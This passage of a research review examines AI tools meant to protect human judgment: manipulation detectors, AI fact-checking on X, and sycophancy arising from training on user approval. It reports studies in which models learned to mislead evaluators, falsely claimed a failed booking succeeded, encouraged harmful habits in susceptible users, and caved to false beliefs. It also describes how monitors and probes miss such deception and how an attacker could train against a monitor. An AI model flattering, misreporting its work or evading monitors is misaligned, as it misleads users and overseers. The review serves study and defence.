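However, the tasks favoured the warden, because most had a right answer that it could work out from the conversation. It could compare the funds' expected returns, for example, or see that an AI building a website does not need access to someone's whole home directory. It did not have to know what Bob would conclude about rents and green space after careful thought. The hiring task came closest to requiring that kind of judgment, since it involved comparing candidates' merits. On that task the warden gave the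 least protection and often mistook honest advice for manipulation. The study therefore gives little support to the parity argument's most doubtful premise, that the advisor can tell whether a message works for reasons its user would endorse.

The manipulator was also fairly unsophisticated. It had 9 to 11 turns to improvise, and its general instructions did not mention a warden. An attacker could write many messages, test them on a copy of the warden, and send only the ones that triggered no warning. The attacker could also train against the warden over thousands of conversations. Nobody knows how well a weak warden would hold up against either method.

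It is also unclear how much the warden's skill affected the human participants. Knowing that a security advisor was watching may have put them on guard, whatever its notes contained. Wachowiak and colleagues call this an open question.

### Live labels, barking dogs and a paragraph of text

Three other 2026 trials help to separate detecting manipulation from resisting it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues placed an animated dog beside a chat window. It barked when a separate AI detected the chatbot using one of five tactics, then showed the user a question to think about. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with the chatbot, which used the tactics at ten fixed points.

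Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words and explains the chatbot's hidden aim. Participants asked the chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and it tried to lead them towards a harmful conclusion.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that did not rely on detection. Before a political conversation, some participants read a paragraph explaining that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side.

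| Tool | People | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watchdog | 150, in five groups | Followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions | Followed 53.7% |
| DISARM | 488 | Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the hidden aim | Beliefs moved 3.3 points |
| General warning | 3,208 | Opinions moved about 8 points | Opinions moved about half as far |

The AI Watchdog figures are for warnings that people could dismiss with a click. Another group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. They followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not clearly different from the groups with no warnings or dismissible ones. People briefed about the tactics beforehand followed about 60%, whether or not they also had to write an example of their own, and this fall could be due to chance. With 30 people in each group, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from forced reflection,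 but it gives no reason to add the extra work.

More surprisingly, the dismissible warnings changed people's choices without appearing to make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, yet 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who saw live warnings flagged no more than those who did not. But half of the people without any help chose a hotel that the chatbot favoured despite its lower rating and higher price, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings. Perhaps people saw no point in flagging a message that the tool had already warned them about. But if they noticed no more manipulation than the others, the tool protected their decisions without improving their judgment, and they might lose that protection when they stopped using it.

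The dog also gave warnings too often. On average, about one warning in three came when the researchers had not planned any manipulation. They did not test it with an honest chatbot, so it may also have made people wary of good suggestions.

DISARM reduced the shift in beliefs by 78%, but it did not have to detect the manipulation itself, because the manipulating chatbot wrote down its tactic before each reply and the interface read that plan. Smith and colleagues used this design because their attempt at independent detection had failed. Agreement between two of the researchers who labelled 100 replies by hand was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the researchers and an AI that read the same replies was between 0.01 and 0.11.

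This should caution anyone who relies on the parity argument, although it may partly reflect how hard the labels were to assign, since even the researchers often disagreed. The warden's task was easier because it only had to detect that the user was about to make a bad decision, not name the exact tactic. A useful advisor may therefore do better to focus on where a conversation is leading than to classify its rhetoric.

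Many DISARM users did not challenge the chatbot even though they could see its tactics labelled. They went along with it in about 40% of their messages. When they did object, they disputed what it said about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

The general warning cut persuasion by about half. This is the hardest result for builders of more elaborate tools to ignore, because the warning needs no second AI and no access to private conversations. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI did not clearly fall.

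Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes people resist honest persuasion. In the debunking experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a warning that the AI would try to change people's minds did not clearly weaken the AI's effect. This suggests that people may keep listening to good evidence after a warning, although the topics were very different. The warning may also weaken with repetition. Participants read it just before a single conversation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated warnings. No trial has yet compared a warden with a general warning on the same people and tasks, so nobody knows how much more the warden helps, although it is more expensive.

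### Looking for flawed reasoning

Other tools inspect the argument itself. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) presents a browser extension that highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests searches, and offers questions to think about. It deliberately does not judge whether a comment is true. Its AI identified fallacies with 84% accuracy. The 18 people who tried it became more attentive to what they read, but also more cynical. Some worried that readers would assume any comment without a highlight was sound.

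AI models detect some persuasion techniques much better than others. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 23 techniques. The models were good at spotting appeals to authority and to fear, but often very poor at spotting red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation. Several had F1 scores below 0.20 on these. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The models tested were older ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and current models may do better.

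Even a perfect fallacy detector would have limited use. An appeal to fear can be reasonable if the danger is real, and the true but one-sided message to Bob contains no fallacy to highlight.

### How AI fact-checking works

Fact-checking tools compare a claim with outside evidence. The best-documented example is the AI note writing in Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while people continued to rate them, and X accepted the first AI writer that September.

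Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the system at SpaceXAI, describe its largest AI writer. The process has four stages:

1. *Choosing a claim.* X collects posts that users have questioned. A model predicts which of them could earn a helpful note and drops most of the rest.
2. *Finding evidence.* Two versions of the chatbot Grok search the web and X, and examine any pictures or video.
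3. *Reaching a verdict.* Each version drafts up to three notes, or declines if the post needs no correction or the evidence is too thin. Other AI models reject drafts that seem unhelpful, badly sourced or similar to notes that failed before.
4. *Delivering it.* Volunteers rate the note, and X displays it if enough of them agree across their usual divisions. A further model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

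Few posts make it through all four stages. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest collection held 682,889 posts. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 of these posts and submitted notes for 8,981, and X displayed a submitted note on 946.

This one writer still produced 52% of all the notes that X displayed that month, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. AI seems to have added to human work more than replaced it. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

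When someone asks a chatbot such as Grok whether a post is true, the chatbot follows a shorter version of the same process. The user chooses the claim, and the answer usually arrives within seconds, without anyone rating it first.

### Where each stage fails

Which claims get checked depends on whether people doubt them. A false post that readers accept attracts few requests, so the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to get one. In June 2026, even the largest collection left out about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote successful notes, and nearly half after the model had filtered it.

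Evidence is hardest to find when news is fresh. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the conflict in June 2025. AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures from other wars were circulating at the time, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025). Readers also often cannot see the evidence they need to check a verdict. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines Grok's answers from January and February 2026 to users who asked whether posts were true. Only 30.4% of the answers named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence.

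Verdicts are difficult partly because many claims are neither entirely true nor entirely false. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which leading models had to distinguish fine degrees of accuracy. They did poorly, even with web search and extra reasoning, but improved when researchers gave them carefully chosen evidence. This suggests that better sources may help more than a more capable model.

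Human experts also disagree. Wack and Warren describe a comparison by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The ratings from Grok-3, a model from early 2025, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Agreement this low makes a verdict from either the AI or a fact-checker a weak basis for deciding that someone has been misled.

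Fact-checking systems can also fail to tell people that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true, so many people who doubted a post probably needed reassurance more than a correction. X's rules do not allow Community Notes to display a note confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on these posts. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note of any kind.

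This makes a problem with warnings worse. Wack and Warren cite research in which labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe unlabelled ones, and other research in which efforts to reduce belief in falsehoods also made true information seem less credible. If a system can only post objections, people can't tell whether a post without one passed a check or was never checked.

The process also relies on a proxy. Developers trained one of the writing models on what people had found helpful, and the filters reject notes that resemble unpopular ones. A helpful rating from people who usually disagree with each other is a better proxy than popularity, because a note can't earn it by flattering one side. But a true note that one side refuses to accept will still fail, and the AI will learn to stop writing similar notes.

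### Effects on readers and their trust

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; journal version 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines with an AI's fact-checks. The AI recognized 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did help. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, people believed it more. The model is now very old, but the experiment shows that detecting most false headlines is not enough, because the AI can also mislabel true ones and people may read "unsure" as mild support.

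Later results are better. Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when people knew that an answer came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity, a rival AI.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested how people across the political spectrum rate AI-written notes. They built an AI writer and ran it on X for three months, producing 1,614 notes. X displayed 13% of these, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts. However, the AI could not see a post until enough users had questioned it, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

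Individual ratings showed a different pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, politically neutral and left-leaning volunteers rated the AI's notes nearly 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning volunteers rated them only about one point higher. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes still scored higher on average, but they were not clearly more likely to qualify for display. The AI did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where there are established sources, and had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

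These ratings measure how helpful people find the notes, not how accurate the notes are. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but that was before AI wrote any notes. A similar accuracy check of AI-written notes would be more informative than another comparison of ratings.

People do not seem to distrust AI fact-checkers in general. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which 291 Americans saw posts with verdicts labelled as coming from an AI or from people. Participants trusted AI more to scan for suspicious wording and people more to piece together evidence, but they trusted the two equally overall. They also preferred verdicts with an explanation. In the warden study, participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out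 of 5 on average, despite its false alarms.

### Who uses these tools

Many people already ask AI to check what they read. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. If each side chooses its own checker, the two sides may get different corrections or dismiss each other's.

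Most users do not make a habit of asking Grok to check claims. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 requests in many languages from Grok's first three months on X in 2025. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something. Across all types of request, 76.8% of the users in the sample had called on Grok only once. Its replies were public but usually reached few people besides the person who asked, whereas a displayed Community Note appears to everyone who sees the post.

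Chatbots might also draw people away from writing notes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary research that linked the arrival of Grok and Perplexity on X with lower use of Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found that whether someone had asked Grok about a post did not predict whether volunteers would later correct it. AI writers have since more than made up for any loss in the number of notes, but they still depend on volunteers to rate their notes.

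Far fewer people build such tools than use them. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had applied to write Community Notes with AI, 32 of them had submitted a note for rating, and 19 were still active, some belonging to the same developer. The warden, AI Watchdog and DISARM are research prototypes. Unlike Grok, they do not depend on a user becoming suspicious, so they could reach people who would never think to ask for a fact-check. But those people would have to install one, or their chatbot's provider would have to let an independent AI monitor the chatbot.

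## Whether an advisor can be trained to serve its user's considered judgment

An advisor that caught every outside persuader would still need to serve Bob. Developers cannot score every answer by his considered judgment, so they use signals they can collect quickly, such as ratings from paid evaluators, clicks on a thumbs-up button, or whether the user comes back the next day. An AI can improve its results on all of these proxies without helping anyone think.

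The best-studied result is sycophancy, in which an AI tells people what they want to hear or gives up a correct answer because the user objects.

### Picking the best of ten answers

Suppose an AI drafts ten answers to Bob's question about Alice's housing plan, and training favours the one he would approve of most. His approval has two parts:

approval = value + appeal

Value is how much the answer helps Bob reach his considered judgment. Appeal is everything else that makes him like it, such as confidence, charm or agreement with what he already thinks. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for value and *k* for appeal. Approval then has a standard deviation of √(1 + *k*²). The best of ten answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and each part contributes to this in proportion to its variance:

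gain in value = 1.54 / √(1 + *k*²)

gain in appeal = 1.54 × *k*² / √(1 + *k*²)

| How much appeal varies | Gain in value | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.54 | 0 |
| As much as value | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Three times as much as value | 0.49 | 4.38 |

In the last row, nine-tenths of the extra approval comes from appeal. Bob still gets a better answer than a random draft, but the improvement is less than a third of what he would get if training could select for value directly. Drafting more answers does not change the proportions. With 100 drafts, value rises by 0.79 and appeal by 7.14.

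The model understates one risk of training because it treats value and appeal as independent, which means that value can never fall. In practice, the most pleasing answer may be one that agrees with Bob when he is wrong. If appeal varies three times as much as value and the correlation between them is −0.5, picking the highest-scoring of ten drafts lowers value by 0.29 and raises appeal by 4.36. Real scores may also not follow a normal distribution, and real training changes the AI so that its later drafts resemble the winners. Nobody has measured these spreads for a real advisor, so the example shows how approval can mislead training but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

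### When training rewards agreement

Developers usually train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief. If the developer picks the best of *N* answers, the change is

*N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1)),

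where Cov is the covariance, *A* is 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not, and *U* is the share of the chatbot's possible answers that score no higher. The formula does not assume normal distributions or independence. Agreement increases whenever agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with the highest scores.

For example, suppose 10% of a chatbot's drafts endorse Bob's mistake and the reward model always scores those drafts highest. If the reward model picks the best of ten drafts, the chosen draft will endorse the mistake 65% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the ten does. If the chatbot almost never endorses the mistake, training has little to amplify.

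To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimization therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher, which on most of these questions was the correction.

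Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person is more likely to share the mistake. If they are right, a thumbs-up from the user who asked the question is a worse training signal than a rating from someone else.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from an answer's training score whenever the answer agrees with a false belief. The right penalty provably stops training from increasing this agreement while changing the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. But somebody has to know which of the user's beliefs are false and recognize when an answer endorses them. An answer can support a belief through what it leaves out, and a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty also doesn't remove flattery that was present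 before this stage of training.

### What happened when developers trained on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small models on human feedback and then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

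Nobody had told the models to mislead, but on the reading task they learned to pick or invent evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but someone asking a chatbot for advice may spend even less than three minutes checking the answer.

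Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. It learned to say it had booked a flight when the booking had failed, because users who heard about the error gave it worse ratings. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them and treat everyone else normally.

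The simulation made this easier than it would be in real life, because the susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. But the result shows how a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people. Adding safety training had little effect on the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

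The best-known real case came a year later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

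User approval misled OpenAI a second time when the company decided whether to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well to it in trials.

### Whether flattery has fallen

The answer depends on which test researchers use. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports flattery rates at or near 0% for several current models on one older test, and treats this as a sign that the test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between them.

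Results are much worse in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a stubborn user who holds a false belief and makes a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. They counted how often the model being tested ended up asserting the false belief. In a second set of conversations, the user's belief was a stereotype.

| Model | Gave in on a false fact within 5 turns | Gave in on a false fact within 25 turns | Gave in on a stereotype within 25 turns |
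|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include a few cases (2% to 8%) in which the model never gave the correct answer. One of the topics was how traffic lights detect cars, which few real users would argue about for 25 turns. Users might well argue that long about a partner or a political cause, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with a model weakening its position.

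Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance neither grew nor shrank significantly across models released since 2024.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared flattery in three generations of Google's Gemini models on a scale from 1 (not flattering) to 5. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. It then fell, and the best Gemini 3.0 model scored about the same as the best 2.0 model. A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. This suggests that the models could already avoid much of the flattery, but that ordinary training had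 not made this their default. The evidence is fairly weak, because a Gemini model did the scoring and most of the people who checked its scores were the author and his relatives.

In a 2026 study of people asking its own AI, Claude, for personal guidance, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic found flattery in 9% of conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where few answers are easy to check. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less flattering than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" (overly discouraging) answers. Penalising agreement can lead an AI to find fault with good plans.

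A model's social sycophancy can differ between its chat app and the interface that developers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models' answers in both. Many tests use only the developer interface, so their results may not describe the chatbot Bob talks to.

Developers seem able to reduce the forms of flattery they test for. There is much less evidence that they have removed the underlying tendency to flatter, or that models will hold a correct position when a user keeps pushing back.

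### Flattering advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested how a flattering chatbot affects people's decisions. Their 1,500 participants faced problems such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed expected it to push people further the way they already leaned.

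The chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made people's errors smaller on problems with a correct answer. Apparently, even a one-sided chatbot raised enough points people had missed to help them. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, the benefit shrank, but people's choices were still no further apart than without a chatbot.

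Participants also rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less likely to choose it again. This is good evidence against the idea that competition must make chatbots ever more flattering. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that companies may already have set flattery at the level users like best, and that level may not serve users' considered judgment. The more flattering chatbot also raised people's confidence in their decisions more than the ordinary one did, but improved their accuracy less.

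These were short conversations about problems people had just encountered, so they provide little evidence about beliefs held for years, or about people who consult the same flattering advisor every day and grow more dependent on it.

### Helping people evaluate answers

The most direct remedy is to improve the ratings. Christiano has described a simple version of AI-assisted evaluation:

1. Developers pick a random sample of an AI's decisions.
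2. People evaluate each decision with the help of other AI systems, which explain its likely consequences.
3. The evaluations are good enough that any decision the AI knows people would reject on reflection can expect a low score.
4. Training therefore favours an AI that tries to make good decisions.

Suppose Bob's advisor tells him that Alice's plan will lower rents. An assistant could point out to the evaluator that the answer leaves out the city's cost estimate, and the evaluator would mark the answer down. In the best-of-ten example, such help makes appeal count for less. If it reduced the spread of appeal from three times that of value to equal that of value, the gain in value would rise from 0.49 to 1.09.

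One worry is that the advisor might learn to plan years ahead while its evaluators can judge only the next few days. Christiano responds by asking what would give the advisor this ability without also giving it to the assistants. He would build both from the same model and show them the same data, training one part to act and another to answer questions about the action. Whatever the model learned could then help with both jobs.

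This is the parity argument applied to training, and it has a similar weakness. An advisor might know that a certain phrase persuades Bob, but the part of it that answers questions might never report this. Christiano has said his own research focuses on such cases, in which a model uses knowledge that its answers leave out. He also accepts that the plan fails if an AI behaves well during training only so it can pursue its own aims later.

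He is more optimistic about noticing ordinary failures in advance, because developers can create them in the laboratory and measure whether a fix works. Developers could adapt the experiment by Wen and colleagues for this, training one model on ordinary ratings and another on AI-assisted ratings, then comparing how often people accept each model's wrong answers. That would be a good test for questions with known answers, but evaluators would still have only their own opinions to go on when judging which kind of city Bob should want.

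### Asking again later

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A developer could instead ask Bob a year after the election whether the advice had been good. By then the answer's initial appeal would have worn off, and he would know more about what Alice did in office.

Waiting also adds noise, because Bob's rating might then depend on interest rates or on whether he lost his job. Suppose a year's delay halves the spread of appeal from 3 to 1.5 but adds noise with a spread of 2. Picking the best of ten then raises value by 0.57, compared with 0.49 for immediate ratings. That is a small improvement for a year's wait, and the AI might be out of date before the results arrive.

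Later ratings also cannot detect a deception that lasts. If an advisor has convinced Bob that Alice's plan worked, Bob will still be grateful a year later, just as Christiano's investors stayed satisfied with the advisors who misled them. Delaying the rating seems most useful for advice on things whose results become obvious, such as a repair or an investment. For political advice, it would work better if Bob first saw an independent account of what happened.

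### Training on arguments that favour the truth

Tom Davidson drafted his proposal to find and patch human weaknesses in October 2022 and published it the following year. He wanted to train detectors that warn people about manipulation, and to use the same detectors to train advisors. He distinguishes persuasion techniques that work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths from those that work much better for truths, such as a deduction the listener can check step by step. Developers would penalise an AI for using the first kind and reward it for using the second.

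Davidson argues that competition would help find these techniques. If a way of arguing is available mainly to an AI that is telling the truth, a detector will learn to treat it as evidence of honesty. Honest AIs then have a reason to use it, and dishonest ones can't easily copy them. Detectors could also tell people how likely a claim is to be false. For example, if AIs use a certain argument three times as often when lying, and 10% of claims are false, a claim defended that way has a 25% chance of being false.

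Signs of honesty risk becoming another proxy. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, AIs that invented evidence persuaded people about as well as honest ones, so citing evidence does not by itself favour truth. A detector would have to check whether the evidence is real. Dai's objection about philosophical questions with no known answers also applies here.

Davidson guesses that the method might let people supervise AI trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they otherwise could. He also says it might bring little benefit, and calls for experiments.

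### Testing advisors independently

Someone other than the developer can test an advisor against a different signal from the one it was trained on. In the Google DeepMind paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that people should trust an AI advisor only if it shows competence, makes claims that others can check and refute, and behaves with intellectual virtues such as honesty. They offer this as a framework and do not test any advisor against it.

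A tester can check an advisor for flattery without knowing the correct answer, by describing a dispute from one person's side and then from the other's. If the advisor tells both people they are in the right, it is flattering at least one of them. The same method would work for Alice's plan, with one version of Bob who supports her and another who opposes her. The two Bobs might reasonably get different recommendations if they want different things, but they should get the same facts.

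Tests can miss flattery aimed at a few people. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 50 random users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Testers therefore need to include people, or simulated people, who seem lonely, trusting or desperate for approval. They also need to keep some tests secret, because a developer who trains on a test turns it into another proxy.

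### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor could also look inside the model for signs that it represents its own answer as false. A flattering answer may leave such signs even when it looks sincere. Tang and colleagues examined models with readable written reasoning and found that the correct position was still present in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where a model gave in. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer left the correction out.

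Written reasoning is easier to read than the numerical activity inside a model, but it may be a less faithful record. Williams and colleagues found that the reasoning of models trained on user feedback consisted mostly of excuses for their harmful behaviour. A monitor looking for admissions of wrongdoing would have missed many of these cases.

Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. Newer methods may do better than this 2024 probe, but monitors should not be judged only on deceptions that researchers planted.

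Developers also have to decide what to do when a monitor flags a problem. If they train the model until the flags stop, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to flatter in ways the monitor cannot detect. To help tell which has happened, they can keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only to check the result.

### When the advisor has another master

All of these remedies depend on the developer wanting the advisor to be loyal. An advisor can also fail Bob because someone else benefits from the failure, and better ratings will not fix that if the advisor's owner prefers the disloyal answer.

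Advertising is the most familiar conflict of interest. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would carry none. Keeping OpenAI's promise would remove the most direct conflict, but a company that earns money from advertising still gains when people use its chatbot more, so it has a reason to train for continued use, which is one of the proxies that can reward flattery.

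A biased advisor can be hard to catch when the options are close. If two mortgages differ in cost by $30 and the advisor always recommends the more expensive one because the lender pays a commission, a customer probably won't notice, but a million customers would lose $30 million in total. An outside tester could find the pattern by comparing thousands of recommendations.

Companies also have political interests. If Alice wants to tax AI companies, the developer of Bob's advisor has a stake in the election. Governments can impose a slant too. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". No training method will make an advisor loyal to its user on subjects where the law requires loyalty to the state.

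Some limits on loyalty are reasonable. Bob's advisor should not help him defraud his neighbour, even if Bob would approve of the result after careful thought. Refusing openly is very different from secretly working against him, because he can look for help elsewhere after a refusal.

### Legal duties of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers already owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty. Legal scholar Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) argues that online companies should owe similar duties to the people who trust them with their information. Such a duty for AI advisors could forbid secret commissions, require companies to disclose conflicts of interest and keep records, and let users sue.

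Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. A doctor's income does not usually depend on working against patients. Their objection is strongest for services that depend on advertising, and weaker for an advisor that Bob pays for himself.

A duty of loyalty would also be easier to enforce against a hidden payment than against a flattering answer, because a court can establish whether a lender paid a commission but would struggle to decide what Bob would have concluded after weeks of thought. A company with no conflict of interest can still accidentally train a model that flatters users, as OpenAI did, so the law would need to require competent testing as well as loyalty.

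### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

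Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to the standard of considered judgment. It says Claude should respect people's right to make their own decisions, avoid flattery, and not encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's reason. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude's advice should give no special weight to Anthropic's interests, apart from harms for which the company could be held responsible.

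The two approaches could lead the advisor to act differently if Bob told it to stop explaining and just say how to vote. His instruction is clear evidence of what he wants now. It is harder to tell whether, on reflection, he would endorse relying on the advisor in that way, and an advisor that overrode him too readily would fail to respect his autonomy in another way.

Writing a rule does not guarantee that training will produce the behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to be honest even when honesty is unwelcome, yet Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 74% of the false facts when Tang and colleagues pressed it for 25 turns. The companies can also rewrite their rules at any time. Outside testers can still use the documents to check for specific behaviour, such as whether a model criticises its own developer as readily as it criticises a competitor.

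## Why researchers give this work different priority

Even if a reasoning tool works, funders must decide whether the same people and money would be better used on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend) or on slowing AI development. Researchers who fear that human judgment will erode often disagree about this choice, largely because they expect different things to happen over the next few years.

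### The case for starting early

Lukas Finnveden makes a detailed case for early work on "AI for epistemics", which means AI that helps people find out what is true. He presents it in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how people could handle a rapid transition to advanced AI.

Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover, and of human extinction, comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want either outcome, so he expects that either would happen mainly because people misjudged the danger. He says his own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he thought people would have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

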